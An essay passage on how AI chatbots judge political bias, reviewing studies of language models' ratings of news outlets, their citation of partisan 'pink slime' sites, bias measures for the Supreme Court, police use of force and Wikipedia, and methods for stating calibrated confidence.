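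The criteria added about five points, since the same program already reached 88.1% with questions the researchers had made up, such as whether a site was pro-Trump. For three other programs, the criteria added roughly one to two points. Most of the improvement came from training the second program on Media Bias/Fact Check's own labels, which taught it to imitate that rater. The criteria are still useful in a way the score doesn't capture, because a user can check a claim that an outlet opposes gun control much more easily than a claim that it is "right".

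Mujahid and colleagues also compared five models' answers with and without article summaries. In the condition with summaries, they gave each model summaries of five articles from the outlet, one at a time, and counted its most common answer. The figures are the share of answers that matched Media Bias/Fact Check. Each task had three possible labels.

| Model | Slant, name only | Slant, with articles | Factual reporting, name only | Factual reporting, with articles |
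|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.6% | 73.0% | 51.0% | 58.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 32.0% | 33.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.7% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.2% | 36.0% | 34.3% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.4% | 75.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |

On slant, four of the five models did worse when given articles, and Mistral did no better than chance. The articles should have helped if the models had learned to judge outlets by their content. It seems more likely that the models recalled a stored answer from the outlet's name and the articles interfered. Mujahid and colleagues offer another explanation, that a single article is poor evidence of an outlet's slant. This is surely part of the reason, since a report on a flood may have no slant.

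Articles helped the two strongest models judge factual reporting. GPT-4o also agreed closely with Dutta and colleagues' research assistants, which is good evidence that a capable model can judge a passage when given the text and a precise question. So a model's rating can probably add information beyond an outlet's reputation when the model reads the outlet's work, but a rating based on the name alone adds very little.

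### The same story under another name

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on language models similar to the one Baum and Gussin ran on viewers with CNN and Fox labels. The researchers showed twelve fairly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of a story with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only by content would choose each outlet about half the time. The larger models consistently favoured some outlets, and mostly the same ones.

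The researchers then gave the models real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, with one article each from a left, centre and right outlet, and had them choose one article. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices a good deal, and most models favoured left and centre outlets. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow the names, so right-leaning articles were often chosen when they carried a left or centre outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes made the skew worse.

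The smallest models chose fairly evenly, but the larger ones showed stronger preferences. Today's models are much larger still, so they may well have such preferences too, though only a new test could confirm it.

How often an outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text does not explain these preferences. Fox News appears near it often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appear near it less often but ranked high. Later training also affects the preferences. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same version of Llama, one finished by Meta and one by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found markedly different preferences. A developer can therefore change how a model treats an outlet, perhaps without meaning to.

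Some of the preferences depend on which name is used for an outlet. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% of the time under its handle on X, though the outlet's standards were the same.

### Why right-leaning sites score lower

Yang and Menczer sorted 2,683 sites by the politics of the people who shared them on Twitter, then subtracted the experts' score for each site from each model's. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly more favorably than right-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues found a similar pattern among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, with all three models classifying right-leaning sites as unreliable much more often than the others.

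The obvious reading is that the models are biased against the right, but the experts' scores could also be wrong. Right-leaning sites might be less reliable than those scores suggest, in which case the models would be correct. If NewsGuard instead favours left-leaning outlets, as Andrew Ferguson alleges, then models that rate the right even lower are further from the truth than a comparison with its scores suggests.

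Some of the gap Loru and colleagues found could also come from the pass mark. Suppose reliable left-leaning sites score 90 with NewsGuard, reliable right-leaning sites score 70, and the pass mark is 60. A model with no political bias, but whose scores were typically off by 15 points in a random direction, would fail about 2% of the left-leaning sites and 25% of the right-leaning ones. Comparing sites with the same NewsGuard score would remove this effect.

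Yang and Menczer's result is harder to explain away. A model whose ratings only partly match the experts' will tend to underrate the sites they rate highly, and in this data those were more often left-leaning. Unless the models' scores were much more spread out than the experts', that should have made the models look biased against left-leaning sites, but they looked biased in their favor.

Another experiment supports the first reading. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites. The sites had not changed, so the scores partly reflect a political viewpoint that one sentence can reverse. Yang and Menczer also cite an experiment by Pennycook and Rand in which laypeople's ratings varied with their ideology, but the combined ratings from both sides correlated strongly with the experts'. That would be a little surprising if the experts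 were much too lenient towards one side.

To separate the two readings, someone would need to measure accuracy without relying on either models or raters. Politically mixed pairs of fact-checkers could draw claims at random from each site and check them without seeing where they came from. A researcher could then fit

score = α + β × accuracy + γR

where accuracy is the share of a site's claims that hold up, and R is 1 for right-leaning sites and 0 for left-leaning ones. The researcher would fit it once to the models' scores and once to the experts'. If γ is negative for the models and zero for the experts, the models are marking right-leaning sites down for something other than inaccuracy. If it is zero for the models and positive for the experts, the experts have been lenient. The checkers would need many claims per site, because if right-leaning sites really are less accurate and the measure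 of accuracy is poor, γ will pick up part of the real difference and make a fair model look biased.

Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence available comes from swapping the outlets' names. It shows that part of the gap comes from the names, regardless of the article's quality. That part could still be fair if the outlets' records justify it, but a model's answer is inaccurate if it presents that part as a judgement of the coverage.

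### When the user asks "is it biased?"

People who ask a model about an outlet's bias want an explanation, but all of these researchers asked for a score, a label or a choice. One of the two wordings Wenzel Neves and colleagues used came closest to a user's question. It asked for the model's "opinion" of an outlet's political bias, but still required a point on a scale.

They also counted how often models named a media-rating organization in their reasons, which is the closest thing to a record of the evidence behind an answer. GPT-oss named one in only 1.8% of its reasons, yet its slant ratings of American outlets correlated at 0.84 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. The prompt asked for short reasons, which left little room for sources. Even so, a model's answer can closely match a published rating without the user learning that the rating exists.

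A fuller test would ask current models the plain question about several dozen outlets, with and without web search. Coders would label each claim in the replies as a poll result, an expert rating, a measurement, an argument or an unsourced impression such as "widely regarded as", and then check the figures.

### When the user does not ask

Chatbots also rely on outlets to answer questions about other topics, and then a source's politics matter only if the chatbot mentions them. NewsGuard's analysts tested this before the 2026 midterm elections and published the results in Politico magazine on 25 September. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 "pink slime" sites had covered. These are partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Six of the sites were on the left and six on the right.

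According to the extract in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of the sites, and only one of those 81 noted that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. If each chatbot answered 24 questions, each chatbot's percentage has a margin of error of nearly 20 points, so the ranking of the other five isn't very reliable.

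NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its analysts also chose questions that the sites had written about, which probably produced more citations than a typical voter would see. The choice of questions does much less to explain why 80 of the 81 answers didn't mention the sites' partisanship.

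Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts think the gap may be due more to how often left-leaning sites publish than to any bias in the chatbots. Ordinary search engines have a similar tilt. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries in the summer of 2025 and found that both the sites cited by six AI search tools and the results from Google and Bing were left of centre on average by Media Bias/Fact Check's scale.

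The tilt is not always in that direction. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a website one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

Models can't have learned the reputations of many sites like these, because the sites are newer than the models' training text. The web address of The Alaska Independent, one of Novaknown's examples, was registered on 30 May 2026. But on 7 August a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, reported on the partisan sites covering Alaska's Senate race and named the organisations behind two of them. A chatbot that searched for the publisher as well as the story could have found that report seven weeks before NewsGuard published its audit.

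Language models sometimes cite outlets whose publishers are unknown. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports for NPR that ChatGPT drew on a network of sites posing as local news, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, and that NPR could not identify the operators. When NPR asked which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

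No poll or owner's name was needed to see the problem, only a look at the site's other headlines. ChatGPT could have added:

The Kalamazoo Beacon presents itself as local news, but all 16 of its stories are about Sean McCann. NPR could not find out who runs it. McCann's affordability plan is worth checking against another source.

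## The same question about courts, police and encyclopedias

The Kalamazoo Beacon's headlines were enough to show whom it favoured. Users also ask chatbots whether the Supreme Court, the police or Wikipedia is biased, which is much harder to judge from a quick look. Here too, people disagree mostly about the benchmark, though it is no longer the average member of Congress.

### The Supreme Court

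Republican presidents appointed six of the US Supreme Court's nine justices, and public opinion of the Court divides by party. Conway (2026), in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*, reports that 71% of Republicans, 36% of independents and 19% of Democrats approved of the Court's work in early September. Overall approval was 43%. It was only 34% in Gallup's poll the same month, according to Lotz (2026), in *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*. About 5% of Gallup's respondents gave no opinion, while everyone in Marquette's results either approved or disapproved. Excluding the respondents with no opinion would raise Gallup's figure to only 36%, so most of the difference has some other cause.

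Approval of the Supreme Court depends heavily on which side has been winning. Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) reports that Republican approval fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58% the following July, after the Court had ruled against Donald Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. In 2015, when the Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, Republican approval was 18%.

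Pollsters have also asked more directly about bias. In a May 2026 survey by Marquette Law School (2026), 64% of Republicans thought the justices were motivated mainly by the law, while 67% of Democrats thought they were motivated mainly by politics. That survey reported no undecided answers. In a YouGov poll the same month that offered "not sure" as an answer, 49% thought the Court tended to favour one group, 25% called it impartial and 26% were not sure (*Supreme Court poll results*).

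The parties roughly agree on the slant of news outlets but not on the Court's. Van Green (2026), in *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low*, reports that 67% of Democrats call the Court conservative, while 66% of Republicans call it "middle of the road". Respondents may be judging the Court relative to their own views. Only 9% of Americans called the Court liberal in that July survey, yet 17% told Gallup in September that it was *too* liberal. The polls differ in date and wording, but some people probably see the Court as centrist or conservative and still find it too liberal.

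### Scores from the justices' votes

Political scientists usually measure the justices' slant with Martin-Quinn scores, named after Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn. The scores use the same method that Ho and Quinn borrowed from standardised testing to score editorials, but apply it only to the justices. Legalytics' *Measuring the Justices* explains that justices who vote together in divided cases end up close together on a left-right line, and those who rarely agree end up far apart. Unanimous cases don't help to separate them.

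Martin and Quinn also let each justice's position drift over time. In outline,

position this term = position last term + a random step

and the model keeps the steps small, so that a few unusual votes don't send a justice across the scale. Epstein, Martin and Nelson (2025), in *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term*, give these figures for the term that ended in June 2025. Positive scores are conservative.

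| Justice | Martin-Quinn score | Liberal votes in divided cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sotomayor | −4.194 | 84% |
| Jackson | −2.795 | 88% |
| Kagan | −1.852 | 72% |
| Roberts | 0.334 | 44% |
| Barrett | 0.530 | 41% |
| Kavanaugh | 0.557 | 38% |
| Gorsuch | 1.104 | 39% |
| Alito | 2.531 | 16% |
| Thomas | 3.114 | 19% |

The three Democratic appointees are all to the left of the six Republican ones. It is unclear from the data which justice is in the middle. The probability of being the median justice is 35% for Barrett, 34% for Kavanaugh and 27% for Roberts. Epstein, Martin and Nelson have since published a report on the 2025 term, so a model should look up the newer scores before quoting any.

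Zero on this scale has no legal meaning. The scores compare justices with other justices, so they can't show that the Court as a whole is too far to one side. A simpler measure, the share of decisions that came out liberal, can't show this either. In divided cases that share was 26% in the 2021 term and 50% in the 2024 term, though the same six conservatives sat on the Court in both.

The mix of cases could explain a change like that. Suppose the median justice sits at 0.53 and her vote decides every divided case. Each case has a point at which a justice would be evenly torn, and she votes conservative when that point is to her left. If these points are spread evenly from −1 to 1, she votes conservative in 1.53 / 2, or about 77%, of cases. Conservative lawyers who expect a friendly Court may then bring bolder claims, which only justices further right would accept. If the points now run from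 −0.5 to 1.5, she votes conservative in 1.03 / 2, or about 52%, of cases, even though her views haven't changed. A Court that rules for each side half the time may therefore still be conservative.

### Why a score can't show legal error

A Martin-Quinn score depends only on which justices voted together. A justice who wrote careless opinions would get the same score as one who cast the same votes for excellent reasons. If all nine justices misread a statute in the same way, no score would change.

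A gap between two justices' scores doesn't have to be political, either. One may read a statute by what its words meant when Congress passed it, and the other by what Congress was trying to achieve, so they will disagree repeatedly. Quinn himself warned in 2010, with Daniel Ho, that the scale may reflect differences of legal philosophy as much as policy preferences. Some votes in the 2024 term also don't fit on one line. Kavanaugh's score is more than four times as far from Kagan's as from Gorsuch's, but in divided cases he agreed with Kagan 58% of the time and with Gorsuch 45%.

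Segal-Cover scores, another standard measure, are closer to expert judgement. They rate nominees' ideology from newspaper editorials published before the Senate voted. This avoids using justices' votes to explain their votes, but Ho and Quinn estimated the slant of newspapers' editorial pages by comparing them with the justices. A model that cited Segal-Cover scores for the justices' slant and Ho and Quinn's estimates for the newspapers' would be measuring each group partly against the other.

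A better test of bias would be whether justices apply the same rule when it hurts their own side. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down Joe Biden's plan to cancel student debt, and in February 2026 it rejected Trump's tariffs. In both cases it held that Congress had not given the president the power he claimed. A justice who voted against one president and for the other needs a legal reason to treat the cases differently, and a reader can check whether the opinion gives a good one. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and lawyers will disagree about which cases are alike.

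Counting party-line votes is quicker but less informative. SCOTUSblog, a site that tracks the Supreme Court, found that about 9% of the 2024 term's rulings split six to three between Republican and Democratic appointees, and that 42% were unanimous. Justices therefore don't always vote with their party. But the count gives a minor procedural case the same weight as one on presidential power, where a biased justice would have much more reason to bend the law.

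Public opinion can't supply the legal standard for judging the Supreme Court, because it isn't evidence of what the Constitution means. In City Journal's *Don’t Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026), Ilya Shapiro defends the Court partly by arguing that Americans still generally support its rulings. Marquette's May survey gives his argument some support, since 68% wanted the Court to uphold birthright citizenship, and it did. However, 73% thought Congress could restrict the firing of independent agencies' members, and the Court later expanded the president's power to fire them.

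A short answer to "is the Supreme Court biased?" could use both kinds of evidence:

The Court has a conservative majority, judging by how the justices vote. You can't tell from those votes whether the majority is following the law or its politics, and Republicans and Democrats disagree about that. In May 2026, 64% of Republicans thought the justices were mainly motivated by law, while 67% of Democrats thought they were mainly motivated by politics. For a particular ruling, the majority opinion and the dissent are a better place to look.

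### Police use of force

Opinions of the police vary by race as well as party. Gallup found in the summer of 2020 that 56% of white Americans and 19% of Black Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police. Gallup began interviewing two weeks after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd, so the results are a poor guide to opinion now.

Whether police use of force looks biased can depend on what the number of incidents is divided by. This is true even though measurements of force seem more reliable, since officers have to record many of the incidents. In this invented city, police use force 100 times against members of group A and 25 times against members of group B.

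| Comparison group | Size, group A | Size, group B | Uses of force per 100, group A | Uses of force per 100, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 |
| People stopped | 1,000 | 250 | 10 | 10 |
| People arrested | 400 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

Group A's residents experience force at four times the rate of group B's. Among people whom officers stop there is no gap, and among people they arrest, group B has it worse. All three rows come from the same 125 incidents. The first two are connected by simple multiplication:

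force per resident = stops per resident × force per stop

The whole gap among residents therefore comes from the stops. The gap may be justified if officers stop group A more often because they see more crimes by its members, but not if they stop group A's members for things they would ignore in group B's.

A gap between a group's share of the population and its share of the people police shoot doesn't prove bias, though population is the easiest baseline to explain. Men are about half of the American population and roughly 95% of the people police shoot dead. Few people would conclude from this alone that officers are biased against men, because men also commit most violent crime. But arrest figures aren't a neutral baseline either, since officers decide whom to arrest.

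The Harvard economist Roland Fryer compared people who had already had contact with the police. His *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019) uses New York's records of street stops, a national survey of the public, and reports of police shootings in several cities and counties. Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some form of non-lethal force in these encounters. Controlling for the circumstances and the civilian's behaviour reduced the gap but didn't remove it. He found no racial difference in shootings, with or without controls.

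Fryer's result on shootings drew the most attention. To get it, he needed a comparison group of people whom officers might have shot but didn't. In Houston he used arrests for offences such as attacking an officer, resisting arrest or fleeing. This group is much better than all residents for studying what officers do in dangerous encounters. But if officers arrest Black people for "resisting" on weaker grounds, the group would include many Black people who were never a threat, which would lower the apparent rate at which officers shoot Black people.

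Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo generalized this objection in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (2020). Police records include only people whom officers chose to investigate. If race affected that choice, the Black and white people in the records are not comparable, and a study based on those records can underestimate bias in the use of force or miss it completely.

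For example, suppose that in the invented city only 250 of group A's 1,000 stops had grounds that would have led officers to stop someone from group B. Officers used force in 40 of those stops, or 16%. The other 750 stops were over trivial matters, and officers used force in 60 of them, or 8%. The total is 100 uses of force in 1,000 stops, the same 10% rate as for group B. But where the grounds were equally strong, officers used force in 16% of stops of group A and 10% of stops of group B. The 60 uses of force in trivial stops would not have happened to members of group B, because officers would not have stopped them. So officers were biased both in whom they stopped and in when they used force, even though the overall rates were equal.

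Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York's police stops and found that the usual method could severely understate racial bias. Their correction requires knowing the share of stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white. Police records don't contain that figure, so researchers have to estimate it from other sources, and the result depends on their estimate.

Other statisticians think the objection goes too far. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2022), Johann Gaebler and colleagues argue that researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision, such as whether a prosecutor charges someone after an arrest. The records must be detailed enough that, among people whose recorded details match, race doesn't help predict how their cases would have turned out under equal treatment. This may be roughly true of charging, because prosecutors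 work mostly from a written file. It is less plausible for police use of force in the street, where officers react to movements and tones of voice that the records don't capture.

So Fryer's work doesn't show that police are unbiased, and Knox and colleagues' work doesn't show how biased they are. A model asked about police bias should give the rates among residents and among people stopped, and explain why they differ. Quoting only the finding on shootings, as many people do, leaves out Fryer's evidence of a gap in other kinds of force.

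### Wikipedia

The best-known person to accuse Wikipedia of bias is one of its founders, Larry Sanger, who published the essay *Wikipedia Is Badly Biased* in 2020. In August 2025, Republicans in Congress opened an inquiry into organised attempts to manipulate Wikipedia's articles, and two months later Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, a rival written by its AI.

Experts have tested Wikipedia's accuracy more than its slant. In 2005 the journal *Nature* sent pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica to specialists, who found about four inaccuracies per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica disputed the method. Because the comparison counted errors in science articles, it is little help in judging whether Wikipedia's articles on subjects such as abortion are slanted.

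Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu's *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) measured the slant of 28,000 Wikipedia articles on American politics, using phrases that Gentzkow and Shapiro had found to be typical of each party in Congress. In Wikipedia's early years, the articles leaned Democratic on average. The lean shrank over the following decade, mostly because people wrote new articles with the opposite slant. Editors changed the slant of existing articles only slightly.

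*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018) compared 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats and were more slanted in one direction or the other. But Wikipedia's articles are longer, which gives them more room for partisan phrases, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed. The gap was also smaller for articles that editors had revised more often.

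Which result matters depends on how people read. Someone who reads a whole article sees more slanted phrases on Wikipedia than in Britannica, while someone who reads only the opening paragraph probably notices little difference. Britannica is only a point of comparison, and both encyclopedias could lean the same way. The phrase "African American" can also distort an article's score, as it did the Chicago Defender's.

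David Rozado's *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rate the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mention any of 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly names of public figures. The passages were mildly to moderately more negative about figures on the right than about those on the left, including American presidents, members of Congress and justices. Rozado found no such pattern for British members of parliament or American think tanks.

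The main reply is that equal tone is the wrong benchmark. An accurate article about a politician who went to prison will be more negative than one about a politician who didn't, and scandals may not be evenly split between the parties in any given period. The same problem arose with the two candidates and the fact-checks. This reply doesn't refute Rozado's result, because a difference across hundreds of members of Congress is harder to explain by a few scandals. But he would need to compare figures with similar records to show that editors treat the sides differently.

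Rozado's use of GPT-3.5 to score the passages is a further difficulty. Khan and colleagues found that changing an outlet's name changes how models judge a story, and a politician's name could similarly affect how GPT-3.5 scores a neutral sentence. Rozado could check this by swapping the names and scoring the passages again. GPT-3.5 was also trained on Wikipedia, so it may have learned some of the associations it was supposed to detect. The same applies to any chatbot that a user asks about Wikipedia's bias.

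Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence there. An article that follows the policy will therefore be as slanted as the sources its editors accept. By 2024, their list of commonly discussed sources rated the New York Times generally reliable and Fox News generally unreliable on politics. A defender can call the list a sensible judgement of accuracy, and a critic can call it the cause of the slant.

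Research on Grokipedia has the same problem of circularity. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, in *What Did Elon Change?* (2025), found that much of its text derived from Wikipedia but that it cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. This won't persuade someone who distrusts those editors. Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result using outside researchers' ratings of the sources, which is better evidence.

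### Where a legal standard helps

News outlets have no agreed standard of fairness that an outsider can hold them to, but courts come closer to having one. Van Green describes a 2025 Pew survey in which 87% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed that justices should keep their political views out of their decisions. They disagreed about whether the justices do this, which is a narrower disagreement than the one over what fair news coverage would be.

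A legal standard can even settle which comparison group to use when judging the police. In 2013 the federal judge Shira Scheindlin considered whether New York's street stops discriminated by race. About 83% of the people stopped were Black or Hispanic, compared with roughly half of the city's residents. The city's experts argued that the right comparison was with descriptions of crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this because nearly nine in ten stops led to no arrest or summons, so there was little reason to think the people stopped resembled criminals. She ruled that the city had violated the Constitution. An appeals court then took her off the case because it doubted that she appeared impartial, but it didn't decide whether her ruling was right, and the city dropped its appeal.

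A model can report such a ruling with much more confidence than it could call a newspaper unfair, if it limits the claim to the place and years the case covered. The law also doesn't address every bias. American courts ask whether a reasonable officer could have used the force in question, and officers could meet that standard every time while using force more readily on one group.

The Supreme Court is the difficult case, because no higher court can find that it got the Constitution wrong. Only the justices can do that, by overruling an earlier decision. In 2022 the majority overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, and called it "egregiously wrong". The dissenters replied that the Court's membership had changed since then but the law had not.

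## How to build a calibrated answer

Few questions about bias have a court ruling or an agreed standard to settle them. A model can still answer most of them directly if it works in this order:

1. Choose the likeliest reading. Someone who asks only whether a newspaper is biased probably wants to know whether its news coverage favours one side of their country's politics.
2. Answer that question in the first sentence.
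3. Give the best evidence of each kind (reputation, expert rating and measurement), with the benchmark each one uses.
4. State a confidence, and attach it to a claim that someone could check.
5. Say what evidence would change the answer.

The third and fourth steps are the easiest to get wrong. Five ratings can look like much more evidence than they are, and a user can't interpret a percentage without knowing what would count as being right.

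### Counting sources that overlap

Suppose n raters score the same newspaper. Each score has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r. The error in their average then has a variance of

σ² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

If the raters were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be σ² / n, which shrinks towards nothing as n grows. With overlap it never falls below rσ². Setting the expression equal to σ² / m and solving for m gives the same formula as for YouGov's respondents, where m is the number of independent raters who would be just as informative:

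m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses these formulas for committees that judge candidates, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the second formula for combining experts' forecasts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown the general idea that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

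For example, five ratings with r = 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 independent ratings. Adding fifteen more would raise that only to 1.23, and no number of ratings could raise it above 1 / r, or 1.25. If r were 0.2, the first five would be worth about 2.8.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine language models from seven families overlapped. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same ability.

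Kohli could calculate r, the correlation between errors, because he had an answer key. Without an answer key for slant, we can only measure the correlation between raters' scores, which is a poor substitute. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, found correlations from 0.32 to 0.86 between six sets of ratings of news sites' quality. Using 0.86 as r would make the raters look more redundant than they are, because they agree partly by correctly identifying real differences between sites.

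A model has to estimate how much raters' judgements overlap by looking at how they worked. Raters who read the same week's articles, consult one another's pages or use the same idea of the centre should together count for little more than one rater. A count of the sources a newspaper cites adds more to an expert rating than a second expert rating would, because its errors probably have different causes. Reviews by a single organisation overlap too. On its *Washington Post* page, AllSides reports high confidence in the paper's Lean Left rating, a label it uses when at least two of its reviews have affirmed a rating or the outlet is open about its bias. That policy may be sensible for a rater, but a model shouldn't treat "high confidence" as a 95% probability that the rating is right.

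The formula also leaves out any error that all the raters share. *Decision System Engineering* treats shared error as a separate term, which averaging does not reduce.

### Confidence in something checkable

AllSides (2025) describes bias as "in the eye of the beholder" and accepts that nobody can measure it with strict accuracy. Anthropic likewise notes that political bias has no agreed definition. So if a model writes that it is 90% sure a newspaper is biased, no outcome could prove that claim right or wrong.

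The AI can instead make a forecast, such as "a new blind panel would place this newspaper left of the median outlet". AllSides uses such panels in its blind surveys, which score outlets from −9 (left) to +9 (right). Five of these surveys between July 2025 and May 2026 produced 25 ratings. The median was −0.47, the score for Reuters in AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Bloomberg, The Bulwark, Telegraph, Reuters, Christian Broadcasting Network* (2026). The forecast therefore means that the newspaper would score below roughly −0.5.

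The Brier score grades such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't:

(p − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the summer of 2025, a model might reasonably have given a 90% probability that a blind panel would place the Wall Street Journal's opinion pages right of centre, given the conservative record of its editorials. AllSides then surveyed 543 people, who placed the pages left of centre, at −2.76. Every political group put them on the left, Republicans furthest. The forecast would have scored (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, compared with 0.01 if it had been correct.

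One miss doesn't show that 90% was too high, since a calibrated forecaster should miss one such forecast in ten. A tester needs many forecasts to judge calibration. The panel also saw only 12 headlines and articles, which may have been unusual.

A small record already exists. In three of the surveys, AllSides compared each panel's result with its existing label for the outlet. The July 2025 results are in AllSides' *Rating the bias of The Atlantic, The Epoch Times, PBS Newshour, Reuters* (2025). Across the three surveys, the panels confirmed 11 of 15 labels, or 73%. These are the average Brier scores of three imaginary forecasters who predicted every time that the panel would confirm the label:

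| Stated confidence | Average Brier score over the 15 forecasts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 73% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0.24 |

The forecaster who said 95% did hardly better than the one who said 50% for every label. AllSides may choose outlets whose labels are in doubt, so the usual rate could be higher than 73%.

Forecasts of direction did better. Of the eleven outlets labeled left or right, ten landed on the expected side of zero, and the exception was the Journal's opinion pages. The standard adjustment for a small sample, (10 + 1) / (11 + 2), gives about 85%. That is a reasonable starting probability that a panel will agree with a rater about which way an outlet leans.

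The size of a bias is much harder to forecast than its direction. In March 2026 a panel placed The Bulwark at −6.57, and two months later another panel placed it at −1.60, according to AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Straight Arrow News, The Free Press, The Bulwark* (2026). Each panel saw ten pieces, and AllSides recruited nearly half of the second panel in a different way. A forecast that the site would score left of center would have been right both times, but a forecast that it would score below −3, which AllSides labels Left, would have been right only in March.

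### How well models state their confidence

A model's stated confidence is not always useful. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, all now superseded, on science trivia, logic puzzles and other questions with known answers. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct.

The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was close. When the guess had to be within one year, they put the chance at 34.2%, but it was actually 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they put the chance at 80.5%, but it was actually 92.0%. If the same pattern holds for news outlets, a model will be underconfident about whether an openly partisan channel leans left and overconfident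 about exactly how far it leans.

Newer models vary widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A model that guessed at random and stated its true chance of being right would have scored 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes much smaller models that state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

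Part of the problem seems to be how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to that signal. Adjusting the output to follow the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

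None of these tests asked about news outlets, and all of them used questions with a right answer. Until someone tests forecasts about outlets, a model has better grounds for a confidence level based on a record, such as the ten panels out of eleven, than for one it produces on request. The model should also tell users where the number comes from if they ask.

### Sample answers

Some outlets need only a plain yes. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025) reports that a blind panel placed MS NOW at −5.08, and that Democrats, independents and Republicans all rated it Left on average. Asked whether MS NOW is biased, a model could write:

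Yes, MS NOW favours the left. In December 2025 AllSides showed people the network's headlines and stories without the network's name, and every political group, including Democrats, placed it on the left. Dutta and colleagues used AI to score its broadcasts from 2013 to early 2025, when it was called MSNBC, and found about 55% of episodes clearly liberal. A new blind panel would very probably agree. These results describe the network's politics, not its accuracy.

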